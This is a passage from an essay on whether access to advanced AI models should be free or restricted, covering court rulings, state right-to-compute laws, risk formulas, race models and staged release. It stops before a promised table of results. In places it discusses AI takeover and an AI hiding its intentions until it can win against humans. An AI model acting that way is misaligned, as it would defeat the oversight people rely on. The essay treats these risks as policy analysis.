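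American courts have given some legal force to the idea that code is speech, mainly in disputes over encryption. In the 1990s the US government required a licence to export encryption software, and it counted posting the software online as export. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written as a graduate student. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that his source code was expression, because cryptographers use such code to explain their ideas to one another. The panel struck down the licensing scheme as a prior restraint, a rule that makes people get permission before they speak. The decision is not binding, because the court withdrew it so that more judges could rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules before they did.

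The Sixth Circuit reached a similar view in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about a law professor who wanted to post encryption code online. The court held that the First Amendment protects source code as speech, but added that judges should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it.

The Second Circuit based its decision in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) on that qualification. A hacker magazine had posted a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The court accepted that the program was speech but upheld an order against posting it, because the order targeted what the program did and not any idea it expressed. Such a restriction must serve a substantial government interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary, a much easier test for a government to pass than the one for censoring opinions.

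A developer who wanted to publish a model's weights could cite these cases, but the comparison is imperfect. Programmers can read source code and learn from it, while nobody can read billions of weights that way, although researchers study them with special tools. A government worried about cyberattacks could also argue, as the film studios did, that it objects to what the file does. And the right belongs to whoever wants to publish, so it might protect Meta's decision to release Muse Glimmer but would not entitle anyone to a model that Meta chose not to release.

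### The presumption against restriction

People who disagree about how far speech extends can still agree on who bears the burden of proof. The Mackinac Center's *Right to compute moves forward in other states* (2026) approvingly quotes Taylor Barkley of the Abundance Institute, who writes, "The government must justify restrictions, not the other way around." The James Madison Institute's *Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America* argues that states should punish bad conduct, such as fraud and harassment, rather than restrict the tools, because existing laws already prohibit almost all harmful uses of AI.

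The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the greater risk at present is the loss of liberty and innovation if the government restricts open models. Businesses would lose cheap, adaptable tools, and officials might gain the power to interfere with people's access to information and services. Cato accepts that cybersecurity and the use of Chinese models in infrastructure raise valid concerns, but it wants policymakers to address those directly without favouring closed models.

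Cato's argument doesn't rest on freedom alone, because it compares two risks. It compares them as they stand "right now" and doesn't estimate the size of either. It also cites a January 2026 study that put open models' performance at more than 90 per cent of closed models'. That performance makes open models more useful to both small businesses and criminals. Someone who reasons as Cato does could change sides without contradicting themselves if open models became much more dangerous.

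A presumption of liberty matters most when evidence is thin. If a government wanted to license everyone who runs Muse Glimmer at home and could not show that this would prevent any harm, the presumption would rightly defeat the plan. But it doesn't settle how much proof is enough. Punishing harmful conduct instead of restricting tools also suits fraud better than mass killing, which is why governments license explosives rather than only prosecuting bombers after an attack.

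### Right-to-compute laws

Montana became the first American state to write the presumption into law when its governor signed the Right to Compute Act on 16 April 2025, according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom*. Two years earlier the bill's sponsor had passed a law protecting Bitcoin miners.

The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) bases a right to compute on the state constitution's protection of property and free expression. Any state or local government restriction on people's ability to own or use computational resources for lawful purposes must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". This is strict scrutiny, the hardest test American courts apply. The Act defines computational resources to include hardware, software and machine learning, and it counts tests and permits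 as restrictions. Montana would therefore struggle to require a licence to run Kimi K3 without strong reasons.

A compelling interest is one "of the highest order" that the government can't achieve by less restrictive means. The Act gives four examples:

- making sure that AI-controlled critical infrastructure has a risk management policy
- dealing with fraud and deception
- protecting people from those who knowingly distribute deepfakes and similar content
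- preventing nuisances from data centres

The list is open-ended, and preventing mass death would surely qualify. A court would then have to decide whether a particular restriction was demonstrably necessary, which depends on how likely the catastrophe is and how much the restriction would reduce that likelihood. The forecast therefore still matters under the Act, but the government bears the burden of proof.

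The Act also requires anyone who uses an AI system to control critical infrastructure to develop a reasonable risk management policy that takes account of a recognised standard. This duty applies only if the system makes or substantially influences "consequential" decisions, a term the Act does not define, and only after the system is in use. The bill that the Montana Legislature first considered would have required operators to be able to disable the AI and return the facility to human control within a reasonable time, and to test their fallback plans. Legislators dropped those duties. The Mackinac Center still lists a shutdown mechanism among the law's requirements, but the enacted text does not require one.

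Montana's right to compute limits only state and local government, so Congress could still restrict AI there, and OpenAI could still close a resident's account.

Arizona adopted a narrower law in 2025. Under it, cities, towns and counties may not restrict a person's lawful use of computing power, including AI, at home, according to a summary by the Arizona House of Representatives. This comes close to protecting the dissident's laptop, though it doesn't limit the state itself. A later bill would have restricted state agencies' power to make rules specifically for AI (Arizona House of Representatives, 2026). The governor vetoed it in June 2026, calling it redundant and a barrier to the responsible adoption of AI (Arizona Senate, 2026).

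New Hampshire considered a bill much like Montana's, but it went to further study and did not become law, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)*. A proposed constitutional amendment would have gone further. It provided that the right to use computation resources "shall not be infringed", and that wording included no exception for compelling interests. The amendment also failed, according to LegiList's *CACR 6* (2026).

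In late April 2026 there were similar bills in Ohio, South Carolina and Virginia. *State Legislatures Attempt to Restrict Local Governments from Regulating AI* (2026), from LSSC, a group that opposes such limits on local government, traces most of these bills to a model from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative organisation. ALEC's *Right to Compute Act* closely follows Montana's text but leaves out the separate duty on infrastructure operators.

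Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US, as Electricity Bills Skyrocket* reports that critics warn these laws could mainly benefit large corporations by making it harder for states and cities to regulate AI projects. Montana's wording gives this concern some support, since "computational resources" can mean a company's data centre as well as a student's computer. Arizona's law on home use largely avoids this problem.

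### Which freedoms these arguments support

Privacy is a reason to let people download and run a model themselves, because hosted access exposes the dissident. She needs a model good enough to draft plans and write simple software, but she doesn't need to train one or attack a web browser. Gladstein could answer that as governments use stronger AI for surveillance, activists will need stronger AI to resist. But a police force can download the same weights and run them on far more hardware, so releasing the most powerful model might help the police more than it helps her.

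The argument from ownership supports letting people download and alter models, including large ones, since a hospital or university can buy the servers to run them even if an activist can't. Full independence would also require the ability to train a successor model, and a legal right to do that is of little use to people who can't afford the training.

Freedom of inquiry and expression gives some support to all three freedoms. Readers benefit from a choice of hosted models, and researchers benefit from weights they can inspect. A student who trains a small model to test an idea also has a strong claim to freedom of inquiry. A company that spends billions on a frontier model looks more like a manufacturer, and free-speech case law allows considerable regulation of what its product can do.

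The presumption against restriction applies to using hosted models, downloading models and training them, including the most advanced ones. No other strand of the case covers as much, but the presumption no longer holds once a government can show that a restriction is necessary.

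## The case that unrestricted development leads to catastrophe

Much of the case for restricting advanced AI rests on how many people would have dangerous abilities and on how competition changes developers' behaviour. People can support restrictions on these grounds without believing that most users are malicious or most developers reckless.

### Many people, each very unlikely to cause a catastrophe

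Suppose that N people or organisations could each cause a catastrophe, and that each has the same small chance, *q*, of doing so in a given year. The chance that any one of them gets through the year without causing a catastrophe is 1 − *q*. If they act independently, the chance that all of them do is (1 − *q*) multiplied by itself N times. The chance of at least one catastrophe that year is therefore

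*p* = 1 − (1 − *q*)^N

If *q* is one in a million, *p* is about 1 per cent for 10,000 actors and 63 per cent for a million.

| Number of actors (N) | *p* if *q* is 1 in a million | *p* if *q* is 1 in 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 1 million | 63% | 1% |
| 100 million | Almost 100% | 63% |

When *q* is small, *p* depends almost entirely on N × *q*, the expected number of catastrophes per year. As access spreads, *p* stays below a fixed level only if *q* falls at least as fast as 1/N. If a hundred times as many people gain the ability to cause a catastrophe, for example, each must become a hundred times less likely to do so. Yearly risks also accumulate. At 1 per cent a year, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe for 70 years is about 50 per cent.

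In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, the physician John Sotos (2017) used the same formula to estimate how long a civilisation lasts once many of its members can end it. The median survival time, in years, is roughly 0.7 divided by N × *q*. By his count, only about two people can end civilisation today, the leaders of the United States and Russia. If biotechnology gave 10,000 people that power, and each had a one-in-10-million chance per year of using it, the median would be 700 years, but the accumulated risk would reach 1 per cent within ten years.

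Sotos thinks 10,000 is a plausible number. He searched a database of medical research and found about 1.56 million names on papers about genetic techniques published from 2008 to 2015, with about 180,000 of them on five or more papers. Writing such papers doesn't give anyone the means to end civilisation, and he accepts that far fewer people engineer organisms. The evidence for *q* has a larger gap, because Sotos chose values for it to see what would follow. His results show how low *q* would have to be, but they don't provide an estimate of its actual value.

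The formula also assumes that the actors are independent, but users of the same AI model are not. Either all of them have a model that can guide an amateur through a mass killing, or none of them do. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that next year's open models have this ability, and that if they do, each of a million users has a one-in-10,000 chance of using it to cause a catastrophe. The average *q* is still one in a million, but *p* is about 1 per cent, not 63 per cent. In this example, the risk depends mainly on whether the models have the ability, and cutting the number of users from a million to 100,000 would hardly reduce it. That favours testing models before release over limiting the number of users afterwards.

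A second objection is that very few people want mass death. If only ten people in the world would attempt it, and all ten already have access, a hundred million more users add no danger, because the average *q* falls exactly as fast as N rises. This is the most hopeful case for free access, and it may be close to the truth for some kinds of attack. But a wider release would reach some dangerous people who didn't have access before.

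The objection is weaker against accidents and loss of control, because these don't require anyone to want a catastrophe. Sotos includes folly and ineptitude in his yearly chance, and he would count machine intelligences among the actors if they had the means to end civilisation. For loss of control, N is closer to the number of powerful systems that people run and alter, and increasing that number probably wouldn't make each system safer.

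More users also means more defenders. If doubling the number of users doubles the number of attackers, defenders have to halve each attack's chance of success to keep *p* where it was. In software they might do much better than that, since one repair can protect everyone who installs it. Sotos points out that defending against a disease requires somebody to detect the attack, identify the agent, then develop, test, manufacture and distribute a remedy before the disease takes hold. Whether extra defenders offset extra attackers therefore depends on the kind of attack and can't be determined from the formula.

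### One optimistic developer is enough

The number of people who can act is a problem even when they all mean well, because well-meaning people can misjudge what is safe. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a group whose members all want what is best for everyone. Any member can take a step that affects them all, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. Each estimates the value of the step, with some random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is positive.

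In such a group, the most optimistic member decides for everybody. Auctions have a similar problem, called the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder tends to have overestimated the item's value. The overestimate grows with the number of bidders, even if their average estimate is accurate.

Suppose that releasing the weights of a certain kind of model would be harmful, and that each developer able to release one has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one developer releases the weights is 41 per cent with five developers (1 − 0.9^5) and 88 per cent with twenty.

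Bostrom and his co-authors give the example of wild rabbits in Australia. Many people could have introduced them in the mid-nineteenth century, and in 1859 a grazier named Thomas Austin did. He reportedly said that a few rabbits could do little harm and might provide a touch of home. The rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

The unilateralist's curse is worse for steps that nobody can reverse, such as publishing a model's weights. A developer that wrongly withholds the weights can still publish them later.

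The same arithmetic is a reason not to give too many people a veto. Suppose a release would be beneficial, twenty reviewers must all approve it, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly objecting. The chance that at least one of them blocks it is again 88 per cent. A licensing system that let any one of twenty agencies refuse would reject many good models. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same curse in reverse, and cite vetoes in the UN Security Council as an example.

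They suggest several remedies that avoid both errors. Group members can share their evidence or accept a majority vote. If five developers each have a 10 per cent chance of misjudging a harmful release, and their errors are independent, a majority will approve it less than 1 per cent of the time. If they can't communicate, a developer can demand a wider margin of safety when more rivals could have made the same release but haven't. Deferring to national law helps within a country, but the most permissive country may then decide for the rest.

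The main objection is historical. Bostrom and his co-authors admit that much of what people now regard as progress began with mavericks whom their contemporaries opposed. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War when most of his colleagues with access would presumably have voted against it. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a reply, reads this as conceding that the historical record does not support the argument. Bostrom and his co-authors concede slightly less, saying only that it is far from clear that more conformity would have helped. They add that people may be more likely to remember the mavericks who turned out well than those who did harm, and that past societies may have been too deferential for other reasons.

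The historical record is a good reason not to require conformity throughout science. It is less reassuring about steps that could cause a catastrophe, because a society that survived past mavericks might not survive a later one.

Developers' mistakes are probably not fully independent, because they read the same research, run similar tests and hire from the same universities. If they all make the same mistake, the chance of a harmful release stays at 10 per cent however many developers there are, and a vote doesn't reduce it. The real figure for a group of developers probably lies between 10 per cent and the figure for independent errors.

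### When developers race

In the unilateralist's curse, each developer considers only whether a release is good for the world, but real developers also want to beat one another. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which several teams try to build the first very powerful AI and can go faster by taking fewer precautions.

Each of the *n* teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, *µ*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures how much the teams dislike losing to one another.

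Suppose that no team knows how capable it or anyone else is. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount, *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth *s* × *e* to it, so the expected gain is *εse*/*µ*. The cost is the extra danger if it would have won anyway. Since it has a 1/*n* chance of winning, that cost is *ε*/*n*. Teams keep cutting until the gain no longer exceeds the cost, which happens when

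*s* = *µ*/(*en*)

If this comes to more than 1, the teams simply take every precaution.

When *µ* and *e* both equal 1, two teams settle on a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams it is 80 per cent. Yet all the teams have cut their precautions equally, so none has gained an advantage. Each would prefer that they all stay safe, but a team that did so alone would fall behind.

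Adding teams can make the race less dangerous when each team knows its own capability but not its rivals', and capability matters much more for winning than cutting corners. Only the weaker teams then take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

The formulas from Armstrong and colleagues give the following risks in this case when *e* is 0.5.

| Importance of capability | Two teams | Five teams |
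|---|---|---|
| *µ* = 1 | 56% | 72% |
| *µ* = 6 | 2.1% | 0.5% |

At *µ* = 6, teams' capabilities can differ by up to six times the advantage a team could gain by dropping every precaution. If AI development is like that, having many developers could be safer than having two. Nobody knows the value of *µ* for AI, and it may change as the technology changes.

In the model, when all the teams know one another's capability, the leader always wins, and its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. A leader that is far ahead can be careful and still win. Open release would shorten that lead and leave less time for safety. *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* similarly criticizes OpenAI's early practice of publishing its research. Its author feared that this would create more close competitors to the rival laboratory DeepMind, some of them less committed to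 safety.

Supporters of openness can use the same model to argue the opposite. Losing a race matters much less if the winner shares what it built, so openness could lower *e*. With *µ* at 1 and five teams that don't know their capabilities, lowering *e* from 1 to 0.25 cuts the chance of disaster from 80 per cent to 20 per cent. Armstrong and his co-authors suggest sharing technologies and discoveries to build trust. Openness therefore has two opposing effects in the model, and which is larger depends on whether developers are racing mainly for profit and power that they can't share.

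A commenter on *AI arms race*, a discussion of the model, makes the simpler objection that a team needs some safety for its AI to be effective in the real world, so cutting corners may not help it win. This holds for faults that show up early, since few customers will pay for a system that keeps deleting their files. But a system could work well for years and still fail disastrously in a situation nobody had tested, and competition gives developers little reason to look for that kind of fault.

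The race model concerns those who build frontier systems. Millions of people using hosted models can add teams to the race only by making the prize larger. The argument is therefore mainly against unrestricted training and publication, and gives little reason to limit what an ordinary customer can do with a hosted model.

### Sutskever's warning about open research

OpenAI's founders discussed some of these risks soon after they started the company. Scott Alexander's essay *Should AI Be Open?*, published on Slate Star Codex in December 2015, argued that if everyone can take the newest AI, the most careless person will always be the first to do so. The essay accepted that openness makes sense if AI improves slowly and is easy to control, because many people would then have AI systems of similar strength and nobody could use a monopoly to seize power. It also considered what would happen in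 a hard takeoff, in which AI goes very quickly from roughly human ability to far beyond it.

In January 2016, Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, wrote to his colleagues that if there is a hard takeoff and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything makes it easy for someone unscrupulous with an overwhelming amount of hardware to build an unsafe one. He concluded that it would "make sense to start being less open" as AI got closer. The email became public years later, and Willison reproduces the main passage.

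In this argument, safety is extra work on top of building a capable system. Open research gives everyone the capable system, but only careful developers do the extra work, so careless developers finish sooner. This is much like the race model, except that careless developers no longer need to be good at AI research.

The argument depends on each of its conditions. If takeoff is slow, other people have time to notice an unsafe system and respond. If developers find a method that makes AI both safer and more useful, publishing it would help careless developers be safer too. Most individuals also lack the overwhelming amounts of hardware required, so the argument supports overseeing the largest computing clusters more than limiting home computers. That protection weakens if the developer publishes finished weights, because many more people can afford to run them.

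The email also gives sceptics reason to be suspicious. Sutskever thought that sharing everything would be the right strategy for a while because it helped with recruitment, and that the "Open" in OpenAI meant everyone should benefit from AI, even if the company kept the science to itself. A company that holds back its research for safety also keeps it from competitors. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the motive is safety or competition, though the safety argument could be correct either way.

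### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The arguments so far concern how people behave once they have a dangerous technology. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asks whether some technologies would destroy almost any society like ours. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed in their effects. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

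Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless society leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from doing things that nearly everyone condemns, and countries can't reliably solve their most serious common problems. People also have a wide range of motives, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too. Bostrom defines devastation as an event that kills at least 15 per cent of the world's population or cuts global economic output by more than half for over a decade.

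He describes four ways in which a world could be vulnerable.

| Type | How devastation happens | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes easy for individuals or small groups | Anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery |
| 2a | Powerful actors have strong incentives to cause mass destruction | Nuclear submarines become easy to track, so whichever side strikes first can win |
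| 2b | Very many people each gain from an act that does slight harm | The climate turns out to be several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases |
| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger, and people use it in good faith | A physics experiment sets off a process that destroys the planet |

A technology can be a black ball even if no single use of it would end civilisation. In the easy bomb example, one person with one bomb might destroy a city. But if such bombs were easy to make, hundreds of people might each destroy a city, out of hatred, for ransom, or out of curiosity. An advanced AI model that gave individuals comparable power would create the same kind of vulnerability.

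Bostrom lists AI among the technologies that could lead to a Type 2a vulnerability. One of his examples closely resembles the AI race. Suppose the scientists who built the first atomic bomb had found a 1 per cent chance that it would ignite the atmosphere, and needed ten more years of study to be sure. They might have gone ahead anyway because they feared Germany would get the bomb first. No one here wants a catastrophe, but if only one side were more cautious, the other might win.

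Very few people want mass death, but he estimates that halving their number would reduce Type 1 risk by perhaps only 5 or 10 per cent. Nobody knows whether a future technology would let one person destroy civilisation or would take ten, a hundred or a thousand. Halving the number of willing attackers prevents devastation only if the full number could have caused it and half could not, which is a narrow range of cases.

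Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Even if the urn contains a black ball, advanced AI may not be it. To use the hypothesis against free access to AI, one needs separate evidence that AI would give individuals or states this kind of destructive power. Our survival so far is weak evidence that it wouldn't, since every earlier technology was less capable.

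The usual objection is to Bostrom's remedy. He argues that being able to survive black balls in general would require both extremely effective policing and strong global governance. To illustrate the policing, he imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. Software scans the recordings for signs of an attack, and officers step in when it detects something suspicious. If the system cost $140 per person per year, covering the whole world would cost less than 1 per cent of global economic output.

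Bostrom admits that such a system could protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never let anyone try an alternative. Buterin and Zuckerberg have similar fears. Bostrom thinks there might be only days or hours of warning, so waiting until a threat appears to build the system doesn't solve the problem. He considers building it in advance and leaving it mostly unused, but accepts that even this could make oppression more likely.

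This objection weakens the argument that a vulnerable world should restrict technology, although the world could be vulnerable even if every cure were terrible. People would have to weigh a possible catastrophe against a tyranny that could be very hard to end, and consider what more modest rules could achieve. Licensing AI developers would not protect the world against black balls in general, but it might delay a particular one. Bostrom thinks a delay can be valuable if people use the time to build protective technology, and Buterin's view is similar.

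### Bengio's reply to advocates of open AGI

In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio replied to people who want developers to publish the code and weights of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI at least as good as a human expert at almost any mental task. He thought that open models were probably doing more good than harm to safety at the time, because academics could study them and they did not yet seem capable of causing a catastrophe. He objected to continuing the practice as AI reached human ability.

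Some advocates say that if everyone had an AGI, the good AGIs would defeat the bad ones because there are more good people. Bengio answers that a good owner does not guarantee a well-behaved AI. Nobody knows how to ensure that an AGI pursues the goals its owner intended, so many systems could be dangerous even if their owners meant well. This is a serious problem for Howard's argument from trust in the majority and Zuckerberg's argument from a balance of power, since both depend on AI systems serving their users.

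He also doubts that the majority would win. A hostile AI could choose the form of attack that most favours the attacker, and he considers biological weapons a leading candidate. He thinks armies have mostly avoided them because a disease can spread back to the side that released it, a risk that would not deter an AI trying to eliminate humanity.

Bengio says that whether the hostile systems would win depends on the balance between attack and defence, and that people should try to find countermeasures. A defender of openness could argue that keeping AGI in a few laboratories wouldn't prevent one of their systems from going astray, and would leave everyone else with weaker tools to respond. Bengio's argument is therefore strongest if an early, hidden attack could succeed before defenders had time to work together.

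Bengio accepts that people can also misuse closed models. But fine-tuning an open model could bring out dangerous behaviour that nobody saw before release, and its developer couldn't fix the copies people had already downloaded.

Bengio wants very strong evidence of safety before anyone concludes that there is nothing to worry about, because the possible losses are so large. Supporters of a right to compute place the burden of proof on the other side, so the two positions lead to opposite policies when evidence is thin.

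Bengio would let democratically chosen governments, not company executives, decide which models are too dangerous to publish. That answers the complaint that companies are judging their own safety, but one government can't bind the others, and a model released in one country can reach people everywhere. He would also limit the power of the few organisations able to train the most advanced systems by requiring them to share control with a wide range of interests and be more open about what their systems can do. Trustworthy outside researchers could examine the code under technical controls that stopped them from copying it. That would help scientists who want to study how a model works internally, but it wouldn't help Gladstein's dissident, because she needs her own copy.

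## The case for controlled and staged access

Bengio would let governments stop developers from publishing dangerous models, but a restriction doesn't have to be permanent or apply to everyone. Several policies between a permanent ban and unrestricted development and access differ in who gets a capability first, how long everyone else waits, and what ends the wait.

### Defenders first, the public later

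Under staged access, a developer gives a new model to selected defenders, such as browser makers and power companies, and releases it to the public later. The defenders use that time to find and fix weaknesses in their systems. Security researchers often handle individual software flaws in the same way, by telling the software's maker privately and giving it time to release a fix before they publish the details.

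The time between announcing a model and publishing it can range from days to months. According to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), OpenAI published the largest version of GPT-2, an early language model, 264 days after announcing it in 2019. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights 11 days after announcing the model.

The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes that American laboratories publish capable open models at predictable intervals, once each model has passed an independent risk evaluation. In return, Congress would grant the laboratories the exemption they want from some antitrust rules, so that they can cooperate against theft and distillation. The paper accepts that few models would qualify, because each would have to be good enough to compete with Chinese models, safe enough to publish, and no threat to the companies' intellectual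 property.

A head start helps little if the selected defenders don't use it, or if the organisations most at risk aren't among them. Commey suggests making public release depend on milestones, such as tested repairs and support for organisations that can't install them alone. Milestones are better than a fixed waiting period, but a laboratory that earns money from exclusive access could keep postponing release on the grounds that defenders need more time.

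### Open release below a capability threshold

Kimi K3 nearly matched the performance of the leading American models at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration then considered action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Anthropic did not sign the industry letter opposing restrictions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained his position in a statement Anthropic published in July 2026.

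Amodei writes that Anthropic has never advocated a ban on open weights, and he calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". His main fear is that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, will build stronger AI than the United States does and use it to gain permanent military superiority or impose severe repression. This danger does not depend on whether the government publishes its weights, since the most dangerous model might be one it trains in secret for its army.

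His second fear is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models themselves will act against their developers' wishes. Open weights may increase this danger because nobody can monitor or withdraw them. But he argues that banning American businesses from using Chinese models wouldn't help, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

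He supports three measures:

- keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China
- cracking down on industrial-scale distillation
- requiring safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed

The tests would cover cyber, biological and alignment risks, and less capable models would be exempt. Amodei wants the results to show whether a particular open model adds risk and whether its developer can reduce it.

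The journalist Mike Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, says that Amodei wants to ban the conditions that make good open models possible. Masnick argues that testing would catch a dangerous ability however the developer had acquired it, so a crackdown on distillation adds nothing to safety and only hurts cheaper competitors. He is right that Anthropic would benefit, but he overlooks Amodei's main fear, which is that distillation could strengthen the Chinese state even if no laboratory published anything. Slower distillation would also give defenders more time before dangerous abilities spread.

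Masnick also objects, in the same Techdirt article, that compulsory testing can turn into expensive paperwork that only the largest companies can afford. Amodei's exemption for weaker models, such as those from startups and universities, answers this objection for now. But if the exemption's threshold stays fixed while training gets cheaper, more small developers will cross it every year.

The proposal is also less permissive than it sounds. Scott Alexander points out in the Astral Codex Ten essay that the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. If models with those abilities failed the test, governments could block most competitive open releases without banning open models as a category.

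Amodei concedes that testing would have to be global to be effective, so China would have to take part. He thinks limited cooperation against AI-made biological weapons is possible because it is in China's interest too. American and Chinese participants in a long-running dialogue run by Brookings and Tsinghua University have examined whether their countries could coordinate against misuse by non-state actors. Without an agreement, a Chinese laboratory could release a model without testing it, and Americans could download it the same day.

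### Adaptation buffers

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, thinks governments should plan for dangerous AI abilities to spread. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she agrees that AI could soon help people carry out attacks that kill thousands or millions, and that some people will try. But she rejects the conclusion that governments must indefinitely keep models with these abilities from spreading.

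Toner's reason is that the cost of training the best model keeps rising, while the cost of matching any particular level of ability falls quickly. An ability that requires a world-class computing cluster today may run on a laptop with a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium. At first the authorities could watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch everyone with enough land, because soil contains traces of uranium.

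Chip controls can therefore limit how many organisations build the next frontier model, but they can't keep an existing ability scarce for long. Toner proposes treating the time between an ability's first appearance and its wide availability as an "adaptation buffer". During this period, society knows what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare, for example by helping infrastructure operators improve their security, stockpiling protective equipment or expanding disease monitoring. Short delays to open releases would lengthen the buffer, as would better forecasts of models' upcoming abilities.

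Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that controlling the spread of AI becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that such control impedes beneficial uses along with harmful ones.

The buffer may be too short. Open models trail closed ones by only months, while Amodei thinks defending against an engineered virus would take years even in the best case. Toner says she is pessimistic about our chances if rapid AI progress brings several new threats at once. She also doubts that adaptation would work against loss of control, because people have no experience with machines more capable than themselves. The buffer exists only while developers keep their newest models private, so her argument counts against both unrestricted access and permanent restriction.

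### Waiting for a first small disaster

Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that campaigners should push for early restrictions only where the first warning would come too late. In other cases they can wait, he says, because the public resists preparing for disasters but readily accepts drastic measures after one, as it did after the attacks of 11 September 2001. He thinks the warning would come too late for AI takeover, because a superintelligent system would hide its intentions until it was ready to win.

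He thinks misuse by criminals is different. If they use open models to break into computers, the damage may reach billions of dollars, and governments will respond. He expects biological attacks to give some warning too, because AI will make attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. An anthrax mailing that would have killed one person might kill two, and he expects the government would then panic and ban everything.

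Alexander concedes that biological attacks are so rare, and AI progress so fast, that perhaps nobody will attempt one between those two points. But he thinks AI will probably make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, and that hacking alone would get people's attention.

Even if the warning comes, a ban can stop only future releases. Suppose the first AI-assisted attacker is incompetent and kills two people with a model that could have helped a skilled person kill thousands. That model is already on many people's computers, and the government can't recall it. Waiting is reasonably safe only if the first disaster happens while every published model is still too weak to help anyone cause a much larger one.

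### Deaths from misuse against the risk of takeover

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, accepts that open models could kill many people but thinks they might still save more. In *When is it important that open-weight models aren’t released?* (2025), he estimates that openly releasing models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would cause about 100,000 extra deaths a year in expectation, compared with keeping them closed and well guarded.

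Most of that figure comes from a small chance of a very large pandemic. Greenblatt puts the death toll of COVID-19 at about 30 million and thinks the models would raise the yearly chance of a comparable pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1%". An increase of exactly 0.1 percentage points would mean 30,000 expected deaths. To reach 100,000, the increase would have to be about 0.3 points, or some of the pandemics would have to be worse than COVID-19. He calls the estimate quite uncertain.

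On the other side, open models let researchers outside the big companies study how AI systems work and retrain them freely, and they show the public what AI can do. Greenblatt thinks this lowers the risk of AI takeover, which he estimates at roughly 30 per cent. He puts the expected death toll from AI takeover and other causes at perhaps 20 per cent of humanity, or about 1.7 billion people. A year of open release would therefore prevent more deaths than it caused if it reduced that toll by more than about 0.006 per cent.

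Nobody can measure an effect that small or be sure that it is a reduction. Greenblatt says that open models may also help outsiders make AI more powerful, which he thinks is probably harmful. He judges that the benefits are larger, but does not fully justify this. He also says that the benefits of open models would be much smaller if companies gave safety researchers better access to closed ones. Such access would provide much of the benefit without giving the models to people who might misuse them.

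Greenblatt advises people who worry mainly about AI takeover not to campaign for or against such releases. He thinks open release would probably be bad once models could speed up progress in AI algorithms by perhaps 1.5 times, or copy themselves and survive without human help. His argument covers only a limited range of abilities, so it doesn't support releasing ever stronger models.

### Whom restriction delays

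Withholding a model delays only those who can't get similar abilities elsewhere. A government's hackers might steal the weights, distil the model, buy access through an intermediary or use a foreign model. Commey calls any adequate alternative a substitute. A small hospital may have few substitutes, so restricting access could delay the hospital for longer than it delays the attackers.

Commey gives each group a constant rate, *λ*, at which it finds a substitute while the developer withholds the model. The group's average wait is 1/*λ* years. The chance that it still has no substitute after *t* years is e^(−*λt*), where e is about 2.718. Release gives everyone the model at once, so the capability it adds for a group at time *t* is

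*q* × e^(−*λt*)

where *q* is how useful the model is to that group.

Commey's baseline rates are 0.95 a year for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders. Opportunists would misuse a model that was easy to get but wouldn't search hard for one. If *q* is 1 for every group, the results after one year are as follows.

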